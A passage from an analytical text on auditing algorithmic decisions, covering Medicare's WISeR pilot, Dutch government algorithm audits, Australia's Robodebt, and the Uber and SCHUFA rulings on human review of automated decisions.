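Plaintiffs often cite reversals on appeal as evidence that a tool makes many mistakes. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a lawsuit against a large Medicare Advantage insurer in which the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90 per cent of denials were overturned on appeal. That figure covers only the denials that somebody appealed, so it does not measure how many of the insurer's denials were wrong overall.

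Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would contest a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials in early 2022 would never have been re-examined.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 5 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed. That makes 500 appeals and 450 reversals. If appeals always reach the right answer, at least 450 of the denials were wrong, or 4.5 per cent. The other 9,500 could all be right, or they could all be wrong. With a share *a* of denials appealed and a share *r* of appeals successful, the error rate *E* can be anywhere in this range:

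*a* × *r* ≤ *E* ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

In the example, the range is 4.5 to 99.5 per cent, so the reversal rate says almost nothing about the denials as a whole.

The appealed cases are also unlikely to be typical. Patients probably appeal more often when their case is strong and their doctor will help, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal, and a former Cigna executive told ProPublica that patients often "grumble but still write a check".

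Even among appealed cases, reversals measure error imperfectly. A doctor may send a missing record with the appeal, so the first denial could have been correct on the evidence then available. An appeal can also be wrongly rejected, as van Terheyden's first one was. Auditors should therefore count internal and external appeals separately and record whether new evidence changed the result.

A better estimate requires a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If independent clinicians reviewed 300 of those 9,500 denials and found 30 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10 per cent, or about 950 of the 9,500. Adding the 450 reversals would give 1,400 wrong denials, or 14 per cent of the total. The Wilson interval used for the planted loan errors would put the range at about 11 to 18 per cent, far narrower than the range from the 500 appeals alone.

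### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation before. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 kinds of service that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections and skin substitutes. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and a private technology company handles the requests in each state.

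Under WISeR, software may help to approve a request but may not refuse one alone. According to CMS, an appropriately licensed clinician must conduct a medical review before every "non-affirmation", WISeR's term for a refusal. WISeR requires this case-by-case check only for refusals, which is sensible if the main danger is that patients lose necessary care. However, a clinician who reviews only proposed refusals will not see the requests that the software wrongly approved.

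Doctors also signed PxDx denials, so the requirement's value depends on the quality of the review. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expect busy clinicians to defer to the software, an example of automation bias. An auditor would need the same file-access logs and review times as for PxDx.

The vendors also have a financial reason to refuse, because they receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care they judge wasteful. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against the model, puts the share at up to 25 per cent. It also reports that CMS's own actuary warned of an incentive to deny as many claims as possible.

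CMS has tried to counter this incentive. According to a question-and-answer sheet hosted by Warren County, New Jersey, CMS will audit whether the vendors' decisions follow Medicare's coverage criteria. The results count towards each vendor's quality score, and vendors face financial penalties for inappropriate denials. CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the model.

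Much of what the public knows about this supervision comes from about 1,800 pages of CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The records show that in the first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six vendors for information or corrective plans. According to TechTarget, the requests described late responses, technical failures and poor communication with providers. These requests are evidence that CMS was monitoring the vendors, but mostly for speed and service. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the records also show thousands of inappropriate denials in two states. Auditors cannot calculate an error rate from that count without the total number of denials and a consistent test for whether a denial was inappropriate.

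Approval rates also don't show how many refusals were mistakes. Officials and company representatives in Texas estimated that vendors approved only 62 per cent of requests at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The other 38 per cent could include unnecessary treatments, missing paperwork and vendor errors. Requests that patients or doctors abandon may never appear as denials. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told reporters that his clinic wanted him to make a third trip, two and a half hours each way, to complete a form, and that he had not gone (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026)).

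Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured WISeR's effect on the amount of care by comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, using more than 310 million patient records. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to their level before the launch, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The comparison with other states makes it likely that WISeR caused much of the fall. Neprash cautioned that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS could answer part of that question by having an independent clinician review a random sample of each vendor's refusals and publishing how many the clinician would have approved.

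## Government benefits in the Netherlands and Australia

A benefits agency may pay, refuse or reclaim money only as legislation allows, so an auditor has to test whether its decisions are lawful, as well as whether they are accurate and well managed. Dutch auditors concentrated on how agencies managed their algorithms. In Australia, a review of a debt-collection system accepted its calculations but did not settle whether the debts were lawful.

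### An audit of nine Dutch algorithms

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, introduced a framework for testing government algorithms because the government had no basic requirements of its own. The Court then applied the framework to nine systems in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to go wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence about government algorithms in general.

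*Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Court's full report, classes seven of the nine algorithms as technically simple. Four of those seven made some decisions automatically, on housing benefit, state pensions, fitness to drive and Covid support for businesses. The software granted applications that met every condition and passed the rest to an official, so a person was involved in every refusal. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the automated rules for housing benefit and three other benefits calculate €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households.

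The framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management, and ethics. It has no separate list of ethical questions, because the Court distributed them among the other four areas. Each entry pairs a risk with a question for the agency, as in these examples:

| Area | Risk | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Nobody can control an algorithm without monitoring it | Does the agency regularly monitor its availability, its performance and its compliance with current law? |
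| Model and data | The algorithm does not work as designed | Which checks compare the input with the output? |
| Privacy | The agency processes data unlawfully | Does it process the data under a statutory task? |
| IT management | Nobody can find out when someone changed the algorithm | Does the agency keep logs and make them accessible? |

The Court asked each agency to explain how it limited every risk and to supply supporting documents. The auditors also interviewed staff and noted what they observed during the interviews. They sent their assessment to the agency, considered its comments and any further documents, and scored the controls again. At least two auditors assessed each algorithm before the whole team discussed it.

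The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if even one important element had a high risk. Most of this work is what Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. The auditors saw the models and could broadly explain how they worked, but they judged the agencies' controls rather than reassessing a sample of applications.

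The three algorithms that passed assess medical fitness to drive, match traffic fines to addresses, and send municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. The other six failed, three of them mainly because of weak IT management. The agencies responsible for housing benefit, state pensions and Covid support could not show that only the necessary staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone could have changed a rule without authority and the agency might not have known, though this does not mean that the agencies paid the wrong amounts. Likewise, a pass is evidence of good controls but does not measure the algorithm's error rate.

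The Court also found agencies that treated the absence of error messages as proof that the software worked. Software can lose ten of 10,000 applications without reporting an error. The Covid support agency used past experience to improve its algorithm, but it never analysed the differences between the amounts businesses applied for and the amounts it granted. It therefore could not say whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications.

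### Passport photos and crime forecasts

The National Office for Identity Data used image-recognition software to check whether photographs were good enough for identity documents. An outside supplier developed and managed the software, and the contract had no clear terms on the algorithm. The office did not know which features of a photograph the software used, and it could not check whether the software still worked properly. It also had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a structured analysis of the risks to people's privacy. The Court warned that the software might reject photographs of people of certain nationalities more often. It did not find that this had happened, but neither the Court nor the office could rule it out.

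The office could have tested for such a difference without seeing the code. If it submitted 1,000 acceptable photographs from each of two groups, and the software rejected 20 from one and 60 from the other, the office would know that the second group faced three times the risk of a wrongful rejection. It would still need the supplier to find and fix the cause. A contract that gives the agency the right to run such tests is therefore as useful to an auditor as one that requires the supplier to explain the model.

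The police failed for different reasons. Their Criminality Anticipation System learns from historical data to forecast where and when the risk of incidents is high. The police had not checked it for bias or assessed its effect on privacy. They had also collected nationality data that the calculations did not use, which breaks the rule that an organisation should collect no more data than it needs.

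The Court was concerned about bias because police may have watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a year, but officers record 40 in the one they patrol often and 20 in the other. A model trained on these records will forecast twice as much crime in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood. If the police then send more patrols there, they will record more offences, and the forecast will look accurate when an auditor compares it with police records. To find the bias, the auditor needs a measure of crime that does not depend on where officers patrol, such as a survey of residents.

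After the audit, the state secretary for digitisation asked the agencies' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms that had failed it could responsibly stay in use. They assured her that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being, and she accepted this. The agencies were therefore assessing their own algorithms, and some of them disputed the Court's conclusions. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

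### Later counts and audits

For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 167 of these were experimental and 120 were in regular use. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system met expectations, sometimes because they had never set a goal for it. The government's algorithm register listed only 5 per cent of the systems.

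The organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems. They classified most systems as minimal risk, and the Court pointed out that they have an incentive to do so because high-risk systems must meet stricter requirements under the EU's AI Act. The count relied on what the organisations reported. A count of AI systems may also leave out fixed-rule software, such as the decision tree for housing benefit, which can affect more people than an experimental chatbot.

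The Court now examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In May 2026 the Court asked for improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses for export checks. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) adds that it is hard to tell how far those checks prevent the unwanted use of goods abroad.

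The police were again among the organisations with weaknesses. In June, the Court answered questions from parliament about iTrechter, a police system that works with profiles (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). The police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment for it. They did support their choice of characteristics with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, and had a public prosecutor assess the justification for each profile. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking characteristic disadvantages a particular group. For about half of the profiles the Court examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. The forecasting system of 2022 had also lacked a privacy assessment and checks for bias.

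### The childcare benefits risk model

The Court had first wanted to include a risk model used by the Dutch benefits office, but the office had already stopped using it. From April 2013 to July 2020, the model selected benefit applications for manual checks. It ranked applications by their risk of errors, and officials checked as many as staffing allowed. A "high-risk" label therefore meant only that an application was riskier than others. If officials had time for 500 applications one month and 100 the next, they would check the one ranked 300th in the first month but not an identical one with the same rank in the second.

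The risk model used applicants' nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. *Algoritmes getoetst* explains that agencies sometimes need to know an applicant's nationality, because housing benefit is available only to residents who are Dutch or have a residence permit. In that case nationality is a legal condition that an official can check, whereas the risk model treated it as a sign that a parent's application might be wrong.

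The model was part of a much larger scandal over childcare benefits, which brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that tens of thousands of families suffered, many of them with low incomes or from ethnic minorities. Its first example is Chermaine Leysner, who received a demand in 2012 to repay the allowance she had received since 2008. The model cannot have selected her file, because the benefits office only began using it in 2013. Much of the hardship came from the way officials applied the law. For years, parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not document €500 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000.

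Amnesty International concluded that the unregulated use of risk profiles had led to discrimination and racial profiling, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Amnesty also said that the official who manually reviewed a file was not told why the model had rated it high-risk, and so could not assess the reason for its selection. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

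### What a reviewer needs to know

An official who knows that a file was rated high-risk, but not why, cannot tell whether the reason is true or lawful. If a parent's nationality raised her risk score, the official would not know and could not object. He would still check her paperwork for errors, and would often find some in a year of childcare invoices.

Officials who handled Covid support had better information. When the model marked an application as high-risk, it also listed what to check, such as incomplete or contradictory data. The official then examined the whole application and could ask the business for more documents. For example, if the turnover on the form differed from the tax return, the official could check both and ask the owner to explain the difference.

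Showing officials the model's reasons can also narrow their review, because they may check only the points listed. As with other AI suggestions, the agency could show the score and the reasons only after the official has recorded a provisional decision. Officials in the childcare cases knew that the model had singled out the file, which could influence them, but they could not test the model's reasons because they did not know them.

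To check a file independently, the official needs the original evidence, the legal conditions for the benefit, and the authority and time to clear the file. After making a provisional decision, the official should also learn what raised the score and how often such files turn out to be correct. An agency can measure this by mixing flagged files with randomly chosen ones. Suppose officials examine 100 of each without knowing which is which, and find serious errors in 30 flagged files and 10 random ones. The model is then useful, but 70 per cent of its flags are false alarms.

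### Robodebt's income averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) used fixed rules and no machine learning. The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits agency, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not supply details, the department divided the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and recalculated their benefits from this fortnightly average.

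A simplified example shows how this could create a debt from nothing. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$100. For earnings *y*, the benefit is:

*B*(*y*) = max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, *y* − 100))

A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives A$500 in each, or A$6,500 in total. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software applies this average to the fortnights when she was unemployed, so it calculates a benefit of only A$50 for each. It records an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a debt notice for A$5,850. The department could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee of A$585.

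Averaging gives the right result for someone with steady earnings. It also gives the right yearly total for someone who receives benefits all year and always earns between A$100 and A$1,100 a fortnight, because each extra dollar in that range reduces the benefit by 50 cents. It fails most badly for people who move in and out of work, and many people claim benefits for that reason.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. They could ask employers for payroll records, and they used averages only in some cases. When the department automated the process in 2016, it removed most of this work and was soon sending out about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to find payslips, some from jobs several years earlier, and enter the figures online. The department was legally responsible for proving that a debt existed, but in practice recipients now had to prove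 that it did not. Not replying counted against them, even if they had moved house and never received the letter.

### What the Ombudsman examined

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reviewed the system and reported in April 2017. The review covered the letters, the online service, the help available to recipients and the fairness of the process. It found that letters were unclear and that the department had planned the launch poorly, and recommended better explanations and more support. It also accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had.

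That conclusion is true in a narrow sense, because the division by 26 and the benefit calculation that followed were both correct. An auditor could have repeated 1,000 of these calculations and found no errors. But the department told the Ombudsman that it had not modelled how many debts the system was likely to overstate. Without that figure, nobody could say how accurately the debts reflected what people had really earned.

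The Ombudsman's report did not resolve whether the law allowed the department to base a debt on averaged income. Under social security legislation, these benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation. Yet the 2015 proposal to Cabinet said that the scheme needed no change in the law.

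A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that both departments had tried to mislead the Ombudsman and impede the investigation, including over how they had dealt with the earlier legal advice. This only partly excuses the Ombudsman, whose office had noticed the question of legality and could have obtained its own legal opinion. After the Ombudsman's report was published, the government cited it in defence of the scheme.

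Individual recipients sometimes challenged their debts successfully. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average was not enough to prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped one person and left the scheme unchanged. In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from a recipient, Deanna Amato, was not valid.

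### What followed for officials

The Australian government has paid far more than any official has. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

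The Australian Public Service Commission investigated 16 current and former officials. In September 2024 it reported that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Officials who still worked for the government received penalties such as fines and demotions, but the law provided no penalty for those who had left.

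The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. An inspector then found that the anti-corruption commission's head had not adequately removed himself from that decision despite a conflict of interest. After an independent reconsideration, the anti-corruption commission opened an investigation into all six in February 2025. The Royal Commission criticised former ministers as well. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denied.

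### Testing whether a decision is lawful

Legality is a separate audit criterion because a decision can be accurate and still unlawful. Under the rates in the example, averaging can produce the right yearly total for a person with varying pay, but the department would have no lawful proof of what that person earned in each fortnight. A legality test compares the software's rules with the legislation. For Robodebt, the auditor would ask which income the law counts, who has to prove a debt, and what the software does when nobody replies. Because the rule was fixed, an auditor could find the error by checking a single file against the law, but would miss it by testing only the arithmetic in a sample of 3,000 files.

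Besides the two legal questions in the table, the Dutch framework includes questions on whether automated decisions follow the rules for such decisions and whether the agency updates the model when legislation changes. But most of its legal questions concern privacy and automation. An auditor could have confirmed that Robodebt used the current benefit rates and had a statutory reason to process tax data, and still missed the unlawful averaging. The broad question about monitoring compliance with current law could have led the auditor to it, provided the auditor read the legislation and did not simply accept the agency's assurance.

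In 2019 the Dutch Social Insurance Bank tested software that warned municipalities of possible misuse of personal care budgets. The results were promising, but the health minister stopped the project because national use required a change in the law. *Algoritmes getoetst* notes that this left officials with more manual work and less information about misuse. Australia's departments had also received advice that their plan conflicted with the law, but they went ahead.

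An agency's latest legal opinion is weak evidence by itself, because the agency may have chosen it from several. An auditor should ask for all the legal advice on the scheme, including drafts, and any court or tribunal decisions against the agency, and have an independent lawyer read them. By the end of 2018, the Australian departments had the advice from 2014, Carney's rulings, and a law firm's draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, which they had never asked the firm to finish.

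## Courts on whether a person or a machine decided: Uber and SCHUFA

In the European Union, an automated decision can be unlawful because no person took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

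A company doesn't need these exceptions if it can show that an employee made the decision. It may also avoid the duty in Article 15 to explain the logic of an automated decision. If two drivers lose their accounts over the same kind of fraud alert, Article 22 protects only the driver whose case no employee properly examined. Companies therefore have good reason to claim that a person checked the decision, and courts have to establish whether the check was real. The AI Act's separate duty to oversee high-risk systems applies even when a person makes the final decision.

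The EU's data protection authorities explained the word "solely" in guidelines they revised in 2018. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A final decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the output and takes other factors into account when making it, according to a passage from the guidelines quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022).

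### What Uber said its staff did

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its messages to three of them gave no details of the allegations, and it told all four that the decision was final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that its software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated each alert using internal protocols and its own experience. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted "on the basis of this explanation" that there had been meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In auditors' terms, the court had a description of the control's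 design but little evidence of how it operated. In February 2021 the same court had ruled that Uber's decisions about other drivers were automated, but Uber had not appeared in that case to defend them.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March ruling on 4 April 2023. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, reports that staff had made the decisions remotely from Kraków, that the drivers had no opportunity to be heard, and that Uber had not made clear its staff's qualifications and knowledge. The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, although Uber still said that two employees had made them by unanimous vote.

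None of these facts proves that the staff were careless. An employee in Kraków can study a driver's route as closely as one in London, and good qualifications do not guarantee that an employee reads an alert before approving it. But Uber, not the drivers, held the records of what its staff had done. The court's conclusion is best understood as a finding that Uber had failed to show that a meaningful review took place. The judgment did not establish whether the drivers had committed fraud.

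Better records could have helped Uber. For an alert about an unnecessary detour, the file might show that an employee opened the route, looked for a road closure and read the driver's explanation. It might also show whether the second employee reached a conclusion before seeing the first one's, since their agreement would mean little if one copied the other. Uber could also have shown how often the team rejected an alert. Clearing 30 of every 100 flagged drivers would show that staff did more than confirm the software's output, but clearing none would prove little by itself, for the same reason that a low override rate proves little.

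### The explanation Uber owed

The human check also affected whether the drivers could get the explanation they had requested under Article 15, because the appeal court held that a company owes one only for decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial role in a decision that a person formally makes. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

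The court granted most of the requests in this case and two related ones against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, but refused one driver's request. The companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because they could give partial information.

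Uber did not comply in full. Six months after two drivers from Portugal and the United Kingdom won a right to an explanation, they still did not have it. In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### A fine for decisions without any human check

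The Dutch data protection authority later examined decisions in which it found no human involvement. Its investigation began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French authority that cooperated in the case, lists the decisions as temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

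Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*. That number excludes fraud suspensions and covers only 2021, while the authority examined 2018 to 2022. The regulator says Uber has already appealed, as Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* reports.

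Suspended drivers receive none of the fine. A digital-rights group that helped the French drivers is preparing a class action for compensation. In a separate collective claim, published by de Rechtspraak as *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber's system also determines, without human intervention, which trips drivers can get and what they can earn. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

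### When a credit score is the decision

In credit, unlike in the drivers' case, the software and the person who decides often belong to different companies. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates a score that predicts whether someone will repay, and sells it to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that lenders decided whether to grant loans.

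OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and sued after it took no action. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 22 could apply to the score itself. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

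The Court examined whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the difficult question was whether a score could be a decision. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice, where an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result therefore depends on how lenders behave.

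The Court also argued that treating only the lender's action as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that treating the score as the decision makes SCHUFA answerable as well as the lender.

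The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception for credit scoring, according to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*.

### What "draws strongly" would take to prove

How strongly a lender appears to rely on a score depends on which cases someone counts. Suppose two lenders each have 100 applicants, 90 with good scores and 10 with bad ones, and each lender follows the score in 98 cases. The first approves all 90 applicants with good scores and two of the 10 with bad scores, so it refuses 80 per cent of the people with bad scores. The second refuses everyone with a bad score, and also refuses two people with good scores because they had lost their jobs.

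The SCHUFA judgment can be applied to a lender by measuring the share of applicants with insufficient scores whom it refuses. If the lender refuses 98 of 100, that fits the phrase "almost all cases" well, though the Court set no numerical threshold. With a sample of 100 files, the lender's long-run rate could be from about 93 to 99 per cent, but this uncertainty would hardly change the conclusion.

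The lender could still argue that its officers reached the same answer independently. Low income and unpaid debts lead to bad scores and would also worry a careful officer, so agreement alone, like an override rate, cannot show whether the officers relied on the score. To test this, the lender could give the 98 refused files, including the debts and payment records behind the scores, to officers who have not seen the scores. If these officers refuse 90, the score probably changed few decisions, but if they refuse 40, it probably determined most of the other 58.

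An auditor can also use the lender's ordinary records, without running a new experiment. Suppose the score needed for a loan is 500. Applicants with 498 and 502 have almost the same chance of repaying, so officers who weigh the whole file should refuse similar shares of both groups. If the lender refuses 97 per cent of applicants just below 500 and 6 per cent of those just above, the score almost certainly causes the difference. Refusal rates of 30 and 26 per cent would suggest that officers weigh other things. This comparison needs several hundred applicants with scores close to 500, and it reveals little about people with very low scores.

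The two files in which the lender approved a loan despite a bad score are worth examining separately. If an officer noticed that the score included another person's debt and corrected it, someone had the authority and a reason to depart from the score. But if both applicants were relatives of the branch manager, the exceptions are not evidence of independent judgement.

It is unclear whether a court would require this much. The Court of Justice accepted the description that lenders refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low, and did not ask for proof that they would have decided otherwise without the score. A high refusal rate may therefore be enough in law, even though it does not fully show what caused the refusals.

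A credit score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses everyone with a bad score, but only as information at a bank that treats it as one factor among many. A credit agency would therefore need refusal data from each lender to know its own legal position. That data belongs to the lenders, so the agency would have to secure access to it by contract.

### What an applicant can learn about the score

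The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK could not get a mobile phone contract because of an unfavourable automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had already held, in a final ruling, that the agency owed her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and had not provided it. The Vienna court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do in practice.

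According to the CJEU's summary, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the formula is not enough, because few applicants could follow it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

In an invented scoring system, every applicant starts with 400 points, gains 30 for each year at their current address and loses 60 for each unpaid bill. Applicants need 420 points to pass. A woman who moved a year ago and has one unpaid bill on record gets 400 + 30 − 60 = 370. If the company writes to her that "your score reflects payment history and residential stability", the explanation is accurate but useless to her. If it tells her that the unpaid bill took 60 points off her score, and that she would have passed without it, she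 can check whether the bill is really hers.

She still has to trust that the explanation matches the formula, because a company might give a reasonable account of a system that works differently. To test the explanation, someone needs her data as they stood on the day of the decision, the version of the formula used, and the ability to rerun the calculation without the bill.

A company can no longer block this test on its own authority by claiming a trade secret. It must submit the information it considers protected to the competent authority or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. A judge can therefore see the formula even if the applicant never does. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as review behind closed doors. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a business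 secret, but the CJEU held that member states may not decide the question in advance with such a rule.

### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after it left the EU but has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The rules allow most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

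A British lender can therefore admit that its software makes the decisions and still operate lawfully. It has less to gain than an EU lender from pretending that a human checks them, though claiming human involvement would still let it avoid the safeguards for automated decisions.

The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies written with the law firm Shoosmiths, argues that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

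California's rules are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. Under the definition reproduced by Syrenis, a privacy software company, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The board of the state's privacy agency approved the rules in July 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

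An earlier Californian draft would also have covered a score that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a significant decision, according to an objection in public comments to the CPPA, the state's privacy agency. The final definition dropped this, so a business can rely heavily on a score if its reviewer meets the three conditions.

The difference matters for a loan officer who reads the score and the bank statements, may overrule the score, and follows it in 98 of 100 cases. In California, the rules on automated decisions probably don't apply because of her review. In the EU, the score itself may count as the decision under the SCHUFA judgment, despite her review. In the UK, the answer is uncertain because the extent of profiling is only one consideration. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

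### Records for each test

To satisfy these tests, an organisation needs evidence from the time of the decision. The following records would be the most relevant to each test.

| Test | What the organisation has to show | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam appeal court, Uber | Staff did more than a symbolic check | Staff training and experience; evidence each employee opened; separate reasons; the driver's reply; share of alerts rejected |
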